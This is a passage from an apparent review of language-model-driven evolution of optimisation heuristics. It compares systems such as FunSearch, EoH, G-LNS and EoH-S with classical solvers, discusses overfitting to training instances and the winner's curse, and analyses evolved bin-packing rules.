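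EoH's method has an advantage over NEH that has little to do with evolution, because it keeps improving its schedule for up to a minute, while NEH builds one schedule and stops. A better test would compare guided local search with and without the evolved rule. The reference values date from 1993, so the true gaps are larger wherever later work has found better values.

G-LNS, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in February 2026, evolves the improvement moves themselves. It builds on large neighbourhood search, a metaheuristic from 1998 that alternates between a destroy operator, which removes part of a solution (in this case 20 per cent), and a repair operator, which puts the removed pieces back. With 50 customers, for example, the destroy operator takes 10 off their routes and the repair operator finds new places for them. The two operators have to suit each other, because a repair rule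 that works well with scattered gaps may do badly when a whole district is missing.

G-LNS therefore scores operators both individually and in pairs:

1. It keeps five destroy and five repair operators. A few are textbook rules, such as removing customers at random or reinserting each where it adds the least distance, and the language model writes the rest.
2. It makes ten trial runs of 100 iterations, each from a random solution. In every iteration it draws one operator of each kind, with a probability proportional to the operator's weight.
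3. The pair earns 1.5 points for a new best solution, 1.2 for improving the current one, 0.8 for a worse solution that simulated annealing accepts, and 0.1 for a rejected one.
4. The points go into a running total for each operator and another for the pair. They also change both operators' weights: new weight = 0.5 × old weight + 0.5 × points.
5. After the ten runs, G-LNS deletes the two operators of each kind with the lowest totals. The model writes replacements by changing one operator, merging two of the same kind, or rewriting the highest-scoring pair together. All totals then return to zero.

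Every operator's weight starts each run at 1. It rises to 1.25 if the operator helps find a new best solution and drops to 0.55 if the attempt fails, so G-LNS is then more than twice as likely to draw an operator that succeeded as one that failed. Because points are summed rather than averaged, an operator that is lucky early in a run gets more chances to collect them. Resetting the weights for each run limits this effect.

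After up to 200 generations, Zhao and colleagues tested the best pair with 500 iterations per instance. They compared it with the same kind of search using hand-written operators, with a version of MCTS-AHD that evolves a rule for ant colony optimisation (another metaheuristic), and with two classical solvers. LKH-3 is Keld Helsgaun's solver, a descendant of the Lin–Kernighan method. The gaps are again in per cent:

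| Method | TSP, 50 cities | TSP, 100 | TSP, 200 | Vehicle routing, 50 customers | Vehicle routing, 100 | Vehicle routing, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-AHD, ant colony version | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Hand-written destroy and repair | 5.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| G-LNS | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LKH-3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
| OR-Tools | – | – | – | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

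G-LNS has by far the lowest gaps of the code-evolution systems, but much of its lead over the constructive ones comes from large neighbourhood search itself. With 100 cities, the best of the five constructive systems had a gap of 9.5 per cent, while large neighbourhood search with hand-written operators had a gap of 4.9 per cent. Evolving the operators cut the gap much further, to 1.1 per cent. Rewriting operators in pairs helped, since the gap with 50 cities rose from 0.37 to 1.24 per cent without that step.

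The zeros for vehicle routing mean only that G-LNS found the best solutions in this comparison, which leaves out hybrid genetic search (HGS), a leading specialised solver for vehicle routing. G-LNS beat OR-Tools in slightly less time, taking 281 seconds against 320 for the 64 largest instances. On the travelling salesman problem, it came close to LKH-3, a leading solver, but didn't match it. Its gaps of 1.1 to 1.3 per cent are about what the Lin–Kernighan method achieved in 1973, though on larger instances.

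### A warehouse problem with few published heuristics

The training data of language models includes a great deal about bin packing and the travelling salesman problem. In *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search*, Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026) argue that automated design is most valuable where few heuristics exist or the established ones fail. Their main example, unit-load pre-marshalling, entered the literature only in 2023. The goal is for robots to rearrange pallets and similar loads in a warehouse, in as few moves as possible, so that none blocks another that has to leave sooner.

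A simple constructive rule may never reach a valid arrangement, because each move restricts the later ones. Bömer and colleagues therefore use A\*, a search method that always explores next the arrangement n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of moves made so far and h is an estimate of how many remain. An arrangement that took 4 moves to reach and needs an estimated 3 more scores 7, so A\* explores it before one that took 2 moves and needs an estimated 6, which scores 8. The language model writes h, and the rest of the search stays fixed.

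The experiments varied the information in the prompt. An earlier variant of EoH, P-CEoH, added a description of the problem, including the layout of the input data, the meaning of each part, the constraints and some examples. Bömer and colleagues report that with this description, the fairly small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote better constructive heuristics for pre-marshalling than larger models or standard EoH did, but a person has to write the description for every new problem.

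The new variant, A-CEoH, instead gives the model the code of the A\* search, including the functions that list the legal moves and check whether an arrangement is finished. This also improved the heuristics significantly, and it let small models on local computers outperform large general-purpose ones. The smaller models seem to have lacked information about the task more than coding ability. For users of code evolution, improving the prompt may therefore be cheaper than switching to a better model.

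The best evolved heuristics also beat the hand-made ones on the type of instance the search had targeted. That could be reason enough for a warehouse operator to use them, but it is weaker evidence of research-grade discovery, because a problem with only a few years of literature has few strong methods to beat. Bömer and colleagues also tested a well-studied problem, the sliding-tile puzzle, but on a 20 × 20 board. The best published methods rely on precomputed tables that are impractical at that size, so the comparison again lacked the strongest competing methods.

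### Earlier systems and the best solver

A system can beat every earlier code-evolution system and still lose badly to the best solver. Comparisons among code-evolution systems usually use the same language model and budget, so they are good for finding out which search method works better, but they don't measure how good the systems are as a group. To measure that, researchers have to include the strongest specialised solver, give it equal time, and choose instances on which its results can still be improved.

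On small random instances, a new heuristic can beat existing solvers only on speed. Zhao and colleagues took the optimal tours for their travelling salesman tests from LKH-3, so even a perfect heuristic could only have matched LKH-3 on quality. Similarly, an exact solver had already found the optimum for each instance on which Liu and colleagues evolved their rule.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an evolved heuristic looks successful, even when the language model is very capable. In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write rules for improving large vehicle-routing solutions. A rule picks a group of routes, an existing solver reroutes their customers, and the program keeps the result if it improves the solution. After 157 proposals, the researchers tested the winning rule against two neural networks and a simple hand-made rule.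 The hand-made rule groups neighbouring routes and gives priority to those it has chosen least often.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on a new family of instances, with LKH as the solver, the evolved rule cut the starting cost by 0.24 to 0.62 percentage points more than the neural networks did. Its difference from the hand-made rule was between −0.04 and +0.05 points, well within the margin of error. Without this second comparison, the results on the new instances would have looked like a clear win for code evolution. On instances like those used in the search, the evolved rule did slightly worse than all three alternatives.

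Most papers in this field support only the claim that their systems outperform earlier ones. That is still an achievement, and progress from FunSearch to G-LNS has been quick.

### Agents against classical solvers

Several benchmarks have language-model agents write a complete algorithm without a skeleton, then compare it with expert or commercial software. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) summarises four of them as showing that agents trail expert algorithms and commercial solvers. The detailed results are more mixed, mainly because the benchmarks define "expert" and "solver" differently.

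In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 36 problems, mostly from a public archive of operations research data. They note that earlier studies typically covered four to seven problems. An agent can submit up to 64 versions of its program for feedback, and the final program has 10 seconds for each test instance. Matching the best-known solution scores 1, and an invalid solution scores 0. The best of 15 language models scored 0.65 with a single attempt. With OpenAI's o3-mini, FunSearch and a simple loop that keeps refining the best program so far both reached 0.84.

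Sun and colleagues also wrote their own solutions, spending up to 30 minutes on each problem with any tools they liked, including AI. These scored 0.80, and the refinement loop beat them on 25 of the 36 problems. Leading solvers take years to develop, so this result is better evidence about speed of development than about the limits of human design.

OR-Tools and the commercial solver Gurobi scored only 0.30 and 0.32. Both are general-purpose solvers, and 10 seconds was often too short for them. Gurobi produced valid solutions to every test instance on only a quarter of the problems, and OR-Tools on a twelfth. An expert limited to 10 seconds would have used a specialised heuristic instead, so these scores don't mean that agents had overtaken classical optimisation.

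The best-known solutions are a much tougher standard. The refinement loop came within 1 per cent of them on 45 per cent of instances, and agents surpassed them on 3 problems, which is impressive for programs given 10 seconds per instance. The agents were less reliable at satisfying constraints. The same loop produced fully valid programs for only 20 of the 36 problems. Their progress came mostly from established techniques. On the travelling salesman problem, for instance, one agent sped up its code with a better data structure and later added simulated annealing.

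The strongest test is *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 learning-based solvers with the leading classical solver for each of eight problems, allowing one hour per instance. Thirteen were neural networks or hybrids, and three were language-model agents using OpenAI's o4-mini. The largest travelling salesman instance has 10 million cities. FrontierCO defines the gap as the difference between a solver's result and the best-known one, divided by the larger of the two, so a tour twice as long as the best-known one has a gap of 50 per cent instead of 100. If a solver finds no valid solution to an instance, the gap is counted as 100 per cent.

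On the hard instances, the gaps in per cent were:

| Problem | Classical solver | Its gap | Lowest gap of the three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set of unlinked nodes in a network | KaMIS | 2.65 | 4.02 |
| Smallest set of nodes that is linked to all others | Gurobi | 0.63 | 5.71 |
| Travelling salesman | LKH-3 | 2.89 | 32.00 |
| Vehicle routing | HGS | 6.74 | 6.52 |
| Facility location with capacities | Gurobi | 0.01 | 7.41 |
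| Choosing a fixed number of centres with capacities | GB21-MH | 0.32 | 70.64 |
| Job-shop scheduling with a choice of machines | CPLEX | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Cheapest tree connecting given points | SCIP-Jack | 0.50 | 5.82 |

The classical solvers' average gap across these eight problems is 1.7 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for ReEvo, the best agent overall, and 30.7 per cent for FunSearch. The last column overstates the agents' performance because it takes the best of three for each problem. Even on the easy instances, which classical solvers can now handle well, the agents' average gaps were 7 to 10 per cent.

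Agents beat the classical solver twice. On easy instances of the unlinked-nodes problem, an agent called Self-Refine had a gap of 1.30 per cent, compared with 1.51 for KaMIS. FunSearch narrowly beat HGS on the hard vehicle-routing instances, which have 3,000 to 30,000 customers. On instances with 200 to 483 customers, HGS had a gap of 0.11 per cent and the best agent 3.86, so FunSearch's win is probably due in large part to HGS performing poorly at very large sizes. Self-Refine's gap on the hard routing instances was 27.5 per cent, so the outcome also depends heavily on which program an agent produces.

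Both benchmarks date from spring 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced o3-mini and o4-mini with much stronger models. In *SpecEvo*, Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran CO-Bench in October 2026, using GPT-5 for occasional major changes and the much cheaper Qwen3-30B for routine ones. Their system scored 3.8 per cent higher than the strongest of the other language-model search systems they compared it with, and ranked first on more than half of the problems. This is evidence of improvement over earlier systems, but it does not show how far the system is from the best solvers.

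*FrontierOR* (2026) compares programs written by language models with the classical solver Gurobi on 180 problems from operations research papers. A program succeeds on an instance if its solution is at most 1 per cent worse than Gurobi's and takes no longer to find. When each model wrote one program per problem and had a few rounds to fix errors, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 39 per cent of large instances, the highest share among 12 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 22 per cent.

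On a subset of 50 hard problems, the starting programs succeeded on 51 per cent of the test instances. EoH and OpenEvolve each raised this share to 76 per cent, and CORAL, a multi-agent system, raised it to 78 per cent. Each system used GPT-5.6 Sol and evaluated only 20 candidates per problem.

However, Gurobi is easier to match on this subset. It runs close to its one-hour limit on nearly all the hard instances, so a program can succeed by finding a similar solution sooner. This also explains why Claude Fable 5 did better on the hard problems, at 51 per cent, than on the full set. The programs could call Gurobi, so some successes may combine a good decomposition of the problem with Gurobi's search. The benchmark's problems come from papers that gave reasons to go beyond a general solver. Matching Gurobi on them is useful in practice, but less demanding than matching the specialised algorithms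 in those papers.

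## Tests on instances unlike those used in the search

Most of the experiments described so far tested a heuristic on new instances from the same generator as its training instances, with little changed except their size. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested the best-known evolved bin-packing rules on other kinds of data. Best fit, the textbook rule that the evolved rules had previously beaten, outperformed all of them.

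### Ten packing rules on 6,064 instances

Three of the five evolved rules came from FunSearch, and Sim and colleagues label them FS1, FS2 and FSW. The other two came from the original EoH experiments. "EoH" is the best rule from the full method, and "EoC" is from the version that stored code without descriptions. The searches that produced FS1 and FS2 used uniformly distributed item sizes. Those that produced FSW, EoH and EoC used a Weibull distribution, an adjustable, often lopsided curve that resembles many practical workloads.

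The five hand-made rules were best fit, first fit and three cruder ones. Next fit keeps only one bin open, worst fit uses the emptiest open bin, and almost worst fit uses the second emptiest.

The 6,064 instances came from 12 public datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million units and lists of up to a million items. The original tests of EoH's rule used 30 instances, all Weibull. Many of the 12 datasets were meant for offline packing, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items.

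The table shows each evolved rule's percentage excess over the lower limit on lists like those used in its search (a public set with uniform sizes, or Weibull lists of 5,000 items). The last column shows each rule's rank among the ten rules across the 12 datasets.

| Rule | Item sizes in the search | Excess on similar lists | Best fit on the same lists | Place across 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
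| FS1 | uniform | 2.47 | 4.94 | 2nd |
| FS2 | uniform | 3.84 | 4.94 | near the bottom |
| FSW | Weibull | 0.69 | 4.14 | 10th |
| EoH | Weibull | 0.75 | 4.14 | near the bottom |
| EoC | Weibull | – | – | 4th |

Best fit came first overall and had the lowest average excess, alone or tied, on 10 of the 12 datasets. FS1 was close behind on most of them. FS2 beat every other rule on one dataset but finished near the bottom overall.

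FSW came last on every dataset, even the one with Weibull sizes. Its average excess was 113 per cent, compared with 5.85 per cent for best fit. If a rule opens a new bin only when no open bin has room, any two of its bins together hold more than one bin's capacity, which keeps the excess below 100 per cent. FSW must therefore have opened many new bins for items that would have fitted into an open one.

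In the EoH experiments, EoH's rule had always beaten EoC's on the original Weibull tests, but EoC's rule did better in the wider comparison and had the lowest excess on the Weibull dataset. This is weak evidence of which version is better, because only one rule from each was compared, but it does show that 30 similar instances were a poor guide to the rules' wider performance.

Sim and colleagues also checked whether badly chosen constants were the cause. They retuned four of the rules with irace, a standard tuning program, on five instances from each rule's original distribution. For EoC, they tried every setting and found no improvement. Across all the datasets, the average excess changed by less than 3 per cent of its value. They concluded that rules this specialised may not improve with any amount of tuning, but their tuning data contained no unfamiliar distributions. FS1 got worse on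 uniform sizes, from 2.47 to 5.16 per cent, probably because the tuner overfitted to its five instances.

In a final experiment, they evolved instances instead of rules. For each rule, they looked for 100 lists that it packed into fewer bins than any of the other nine, and they succeeded for every rule except next fit, even FSW. They then ran each rule on the 800 lists where another rule was best. FS2 came within 1 per cent of the best result on 28 per cent of them, FS1 on 20 per cent and best fit on 12 per cent. However, all these lists had item sizes from the uniform distribution used to evolve FS1 and FS2, so this is evidence that the two rules handle unusual orderings of familiar sizes well, but not that they handle unfamiliar sizes.

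### How a search fits its training instances

Anything that all the training instances have in common can end up in the evolved code, because relying on it costs no points.

One such thing is the unit of measurement. FSW scores a bin with free space b for an item of size s from the sum

(b − b_max)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where b_max is the largest free space in any bin. (The rule then changes some signs and subtracts neighbouring bins' scores, which leaves the balance between the three terms as it is.) Suppose a company records its sizes in millimetres instead of centimetres. The first term becomes ten times as large, the second stays the same, and the third shrinks to a tenth. FSW may then pack the same boxes differently, whereas best fit makes the same choices in any unit.

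Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EoH-S*, reran published rules on Weibull lists that differed from the original ones mainly in length or bin capacity. The excess is again in per cent:

| Rule | 200–500 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 10,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| FunSearch's rule | 25.1 | 61.7 | 12.1 |
| EoH's rule | 12.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

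FunSearch's rule performed very badly with larger bins, but EoH's did not. On short lists, both rules did much worse than best fit. This is probably because EoH's search used lists of 5,000 items, where it helps to leave a gap open until a matching item arrives. On a list of 300 items, a matching item may never arrive.

### The best of a thousand equal candidates

The winner's training score tends to be better than its score on new instances, even when those instances come from the same source as the training set. Suppose a search has produced 1,000 rules that all have a true gap of 1 per cent, and a small training set measures each gap with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points. Some rules will have measured gaps below 1 per cent by chance, and the search will keep the rule with the smallest measured gap.

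Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors, in standard errors:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the winner appears 3.24 × 0.2 = 0.65 points better than it is. Its reported gap would be about 0.35 per cent, although choosing it achieved nothing. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates:

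| Candidates | Average luck of the winner, in standard errors | With a standard error of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0.97 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the "optimizer's curse" in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is also known as the winner's curse. The effect is weaker when the candidates differ in true value, because more of the winner's lead then comes from merit. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the average overstatement for three options is 0.85 standard deviations if they are equally good, 0.54 if their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they lie three apart.

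The errors in the candidates' scores are not independent, because every candidate runs on the same instances. If the training lists are easy to pack, all the rules look better by a similar amount and their ranking stays the same. But a list can also contain a sequence that happens to suit one rule and not another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) therefore splits the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each, and only the specific part gives the winner an undeserved lead.

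If the shared part accounts for three quarters of the variance in the example, the standard error of the specific part is 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1 points. The overstatement then halves to 0.32 points. It would disappear only if the sample affected every rule in the same way.

If the rules' true gaps also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, then by Hu and Tang's formulas the winner would look 0.46 points better than the average candidate, and half of that lead would be real. Selection on a noisy score still finds better rules, but it exaggerates their advantage.

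A real search also reuses the same instances across generations. Hu and Tang measured the effect of such reuse in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on fresh items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The experiments involved no evolved code, so these figures don't carry over to packing rules. In both settings, though, scoring the starting and final versions on items that the search never used removes the bias on average.

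Most papers on evolved heuristics already report results on fresh instances, so luck in selection can't explain leads of 3 points over best fit. But fresh instances from the same generator would not have exposed FSW's weakness, because FSW does very well on them.

### Evolving a set of rules: EoH-S

Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that one rule can't be best on every kind of instance, so a search should produce a small set of rules with different strengths. EoH-S gives a set H the average, over all m training instances, of the best result that any of its members achieves:

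F(H) = (1/m) × sum over instances i of the lowest cost f_i(h) among all h in H

In the earlier bin-packing example, best fit used 3, 3 and 2 bins on the three lists, and its child used 2, 2 and 3. Using the better of the two rules on each list packs every list into 2 bins, so the pair scores 2.00, compared with 2.67 for best fit alone and 2.33 for its child alone.

EoH-S keeps ten rules and generates ten new ones in each generation. About half of the new rules come from a prompt that gives the model the two rules with the largest difference in results, summed over all instances, and tells it to write a rule distinct from existing designs. For best fit and its child, this difference is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The rest come from a prompt to revise a single rule. EoH-S then selects ten of the twenty rules, starting with the one with the best average and repeatedly adding whichever lowers F the most.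 In the example it would take the child, then best fit. First fit would add nothing, because it gets the same results as best fit. Selecting by average instead raised the gap on the training lists from 3.26 to 3.73 per cent, a larger increase than removing either prompt caused.

For the travelling salesman problem, the researchers trained constructive rules on clustered cities and tested them on uniformly spread ones. The gaps in per cent were:

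| Method | 50 cities | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, best rule | 14.2 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 19.4 |
| EoH, ten best rules | 7.9 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| EoH-S, ten rules | 4.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

The first two rows show that running ten rules and keeping the shortest tour helps considerably, even when the search did not choose the rules for variety. Choosing them for variety brings another large gain. However, running ten rules takes ten times the computing time of running one, and textbook improvement methods such as 2-opt can also make good use of extra time.

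The score is too generous for online bin packing because it counts the best of ten packings of the whole list, while in practice each placement is final. A user would have to choose one rule in advance, and Liu, Liu and colleagues leave that choice to future work. Even when the best result is counted, the set's excess was only 0.1 to 0.5 points below that of EoH's single rule on four public datasets with unfamiliar item sizes, but it was 4.3 points below on a fifth. The training lists varied in length but all had Weibull-distributed item sizes, so the search did not favor rules suited to other distributions.

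Two newer systems are designed to widen that range. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) sorts instances into a grid by measurable features, such as the distribution of distances between cities, and keeps a specialist heuristic for each cell. It takes two heuristics from distant parts of the grid and evolves instances on which one clearly beats the other. These instances fill new cells and show where each heuristic is strong. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) also selects heuristics by how well they collectively cover the training instances, and it trains the language model during the search.

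### Evolving the optimiser: MoH

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization*, go up a level. FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo each have a fixed, human-written procedure for choosing parents and prompting the model. In MoH, the language model writes this procedure too, in the form of a program called an optimiser. Each round of the search has three steps:

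1. The current best optimiser prompts the model to write several new optimisers. It can use its own code as a starting point.
2. Each new optimiser evolves heuristics for several tasks, such as tours of 20, 50, 100 and 200 cities.
3. MoH scores the optimiser by the gaps of its best heuristics, weighted by problem size, and the highest-scoring optimiser runs the next round.

The 200-city task counts for 200/370, or 54 per cent, of the score. Large instances get more weight because heuristics usually perform worse as problems grow. Some of the resulting optimisers resembled simulated annealing, tabu search and other known strategies, and the most successful were hybrids.

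After training on up to 200 cities, Shi and colleagues tested MoH on 500 and 1,000. They gave the other systems the same mixed training sizes and the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. The table compares MoH with the best result from any other code-evolution system, as gaps in per cent:

| Kind of heuristic | MoH, 500 cities | Best other system | MoH, 1,000 cities | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
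| Constructive rule | 14.2 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| Rule inside guided local search | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 2.66 |
| Rule inside a stronger version of that search | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.39 |

MoH's advantage is clearest at 1,000 cities with the standard guided local search. The advantage almost disappears with the stronger version, which adds human knowledge about distances, because that version helped the other systems' rules far more than it helped MoH's. All figures are for the best heuristic of three runs, so a typical run would be worse.

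A trained optimiser also runs for ten more iterations at test time and can tailor a heuristic to the new size. Good results at 1,000 cities are therefore evidence that the search procedure transfers, and weaker evidence that a fixed heuristic does. Shi and colleagues limit their main claim to changes of size and expect that one trained optimiser may not do well on very different problems.

### Searching for hard instances: RAISE

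Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, tested these replies on five new distributions of item sizes. They reran EoH and ReEvo on five Weibull lists with GPT-5-mini, and took MoH's published rule and the best single rule from a run of EoH-S. The lists had 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. The excess in per cent was:

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
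|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| MoH | 5.28 | 6.53 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 5.11 | 3.86 |
| EoH-S, one rule | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

EoH, ReEvo and MoH lost to best fit on four of the five distributions, which agrees with what Sim and colleagues found for older rules. MoH's training on several sizes evidently did not prepare its rule for other distributions. But a change of distribution doesn't always hurt, since every evolved rule beat best fit on lognormal sizes.

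Every five generations, RAISE takes the best rule so far and searches for a mix of item sizes on which that rule does badly. This inner search needs no language model. The mix may differ from the training data only by a set amount, to avoid training on unrealistic cases. RAISE then adds the resulting hard instance to the training set and rescores all the rules. Without the hard instances, the excess, averaged over all list lengths and capacities, rose from 1.95 to 3.60 per cent.

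The outcome depends on how much difference RAISE allows. Liu, Figalli and colleagues tried four limits, and the table shows the result for the best one. The other three averaged 1.93, 2.02 and 2.86 per cent, so two of the four did worse than best fit. Choosing the limit based on these results would be another case of the winner's curse.

Bin packing may also be an unusually hard case for evolved rules, because best fit is simple and very robust. In the same study, EoH and ReEvo clearly beat three standard dispatching rules for online job scheduling, averaged over five distributions of processing times. In online vehicle routing, EoH did slightly worse than the best hand-made insertion rule with 5 vehicles but better with 10 and 15.

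### When a specialised rule is enough

A company that packs the same range of products every day has little need for a rule that works on all 12 public datasets. On Weibull lists of 5,000 items, FSW saves more than 30 bins per 1,000 compared with best fit. If the company's orders resemble those lists, FSW's failures on other kinds of instances don't affect it.

Gungordu and colleagues argue for specialized heuristics by citing the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, under which no method beats another on average over all possible problems. The theorem is weak support, because the problems people face are a tiny and fairly regular part of all possible ones. One heuristic, best fit, did best on 10 of 12 quite different datasets. The better argument for specialized heuristics is that they do better on instances like those used in the search, as older work with genetic programming also found.

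Sim and colleagues object that a specialized heuristic has to save enough to cover the cost of finding it. They cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 and 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours for one FunSearch experiment. That cost has since fallen steeply. The searches in the EoH-S study each took about three hours on a single desktop processor and about 2,000 calls to a language model. At the price that Ye and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, those calls would cost less than a dollar. A company could rerun such a search every month, or whenever its products change. Rerunning is much less attractive if scoring one candidate takes 20 minutes, as in the chip-design problem that Ye and colleagues studied.

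The remaining danger is that the data changes and nobody notices, since a rule like FSW can use twice as many bins as necessary on unfamiliar data. In packing, a company can easily guard against this by replaying each day's list of items with best fit and switching back if best fit would have used fewer bins. This works because the items that arrive don't depend on how the company packs them. Such checks are harder where a decision affects what happens next, for example if late deliveries lead customers to order less.

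The search procedure is arguably more general than the rules it produces, because it can find a new rule for each company. People still have to collect the training instances, though, and which ones they collect largely determines where the rule will work.

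## Expert analysis of the evolved bin-packing rules

Benchmarks measure how well a rule packs, but someone has to read the code to learn whether it contains an idea. Herrmann and Pallez, two scheduling researchers at French public institutes, read the code of three evolved rules for *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025). The rules were c12 and c14 from FunSearch and the best rule from EoH. They concluded that all three follow one simple principle, which two numbers can express, and that the search had tuned a familiar kind of strategy without making a mathematical discovery.

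### A rule that refuses awkward gaps

FunSearch evolved c12 on 20 lists of 120 items. Bins hold 150 units, and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The rule considers only how much space would remain in a bin after the item goes in:

| Space that would remain | Priority of the bin |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

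The item goes into the bin with the highest priority, or the earliest such bin if there is a tie. An empty bin is always available, and its priority is always 0.99 because even the largest item would leave 50 units in it. A bin that would have 8 to 21 units left is therefore never chosen. The code distinguishes six cases within that range, but the differences between them have no effect.

Suppose one bin has 60 units free and an item of size 50 arrives. Best fit puts it there and leaves 10 units, which no later item can fill because the smallest item has size 20. Under c12, that bin's priority is 0.95, so the item goes into a new bin. If the next two items have sizes 60 and 100, they fill the two bins exactly. Best fit would need a third bin for the same items.

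Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already observed in 2023 that several of FunSearch's rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that keeps more space. Herrmann and Pallez made this description exact enough to test by writing a simplified rule. It applies best fit where less than 7 units would remain, and otherwise applies first fit to bins that would keep more than 21. On 1,000 lists of 500 items, their rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8 per cent of cases and never differed by more than one bin. Both rules used about 2 per cent fewer bins than best fit.

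### Code that hides what it does

The c14 rule, which Sim and colleagues tested as FSW, is much harder to follow. FunSearch evolved it for bins of 100 units and Weibull-distributed items. It computes the three-term sum given earlier for each bin with room for the item, and makes the result negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. Without its last line, the rule would place the item in a bin it fills exactly, or open a new bin if there were none. The last line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

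As a result, the order of the bins can change the decision. Take an item of size 20 and two open bins, one with 30 units free and one with 70, followed by empty bins:

| Order of the open bins | Score of the bin with 30 free | Score of the bin with 70 free | Score of the first empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 70 | −247 | 190 | 32 | the bin with 70 free |
| 70, then 30 | −190 | −58 | 221 | a new bin |

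Nothing about packing explains why the order should matter, so Herrmann and Pallez stopped reading the code and observed c14's decisions. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. When neither rule opened a new bin, both usually chose the same one. However, c14 often opened a new bin where worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20 units. Roughly, c14 takes a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest bin if that would leave a gap of more than 20 units, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and c14's actual choices differ noticeably from this summary.

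EoH's rule, evolved on the same five lists, depends only on the item's size s and the bin's free space b. With d = b − s for the space that would remain, its score is equivalent to

score = b / ((e^d + 0.7) × e^d) + (s/b) × √d + (0.5 if b > 4s)

Herrmann and Pallez found this formula largely hard to explain, but a few values reveal the pattern. For an item of size 40, they are:

| Space that would remain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 (new bin) |
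|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.13 | 3.10 |

The first term is large only for a very tight fit. The second rises with the remaining space until that space equals the item's size, then slowly falls. For an item of size 40, an open bin therefore scores higher than a new one only if it would have 0, 1 or at least 27 units left. The upper cut-off is s²/(100 − s), where s is the item's size, so it drops to 13 for an item of size 30. Like c12, EoH's rule avoids leaving awkward gaps, but which gaps count as awkward depends on the item's size.

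For c14, Herrmann and Pallez's complaint is justified. They count a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Anyone can read the few lines of c14, but two specialists needed several rounds of experiments to predict its behaviour, as they would have for a program whose code they could not see. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues called FunSearch's programs interpretable, they claimed only that the programs are easier to understand than a long list of numbers.

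### Two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared principle into a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some open bin, put it in the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins that would keep at least about b units, and choose among them by first fit, best fit or worst fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The name of each version gives the method used in step 2. They compared the best version for each of the original distributions with the evolved rules:

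| Item sizes | Two-threshold rule | Saving over the evolved rules | Saving over best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20–100 | ab-FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% fewer bins than c12 | 2.71% |
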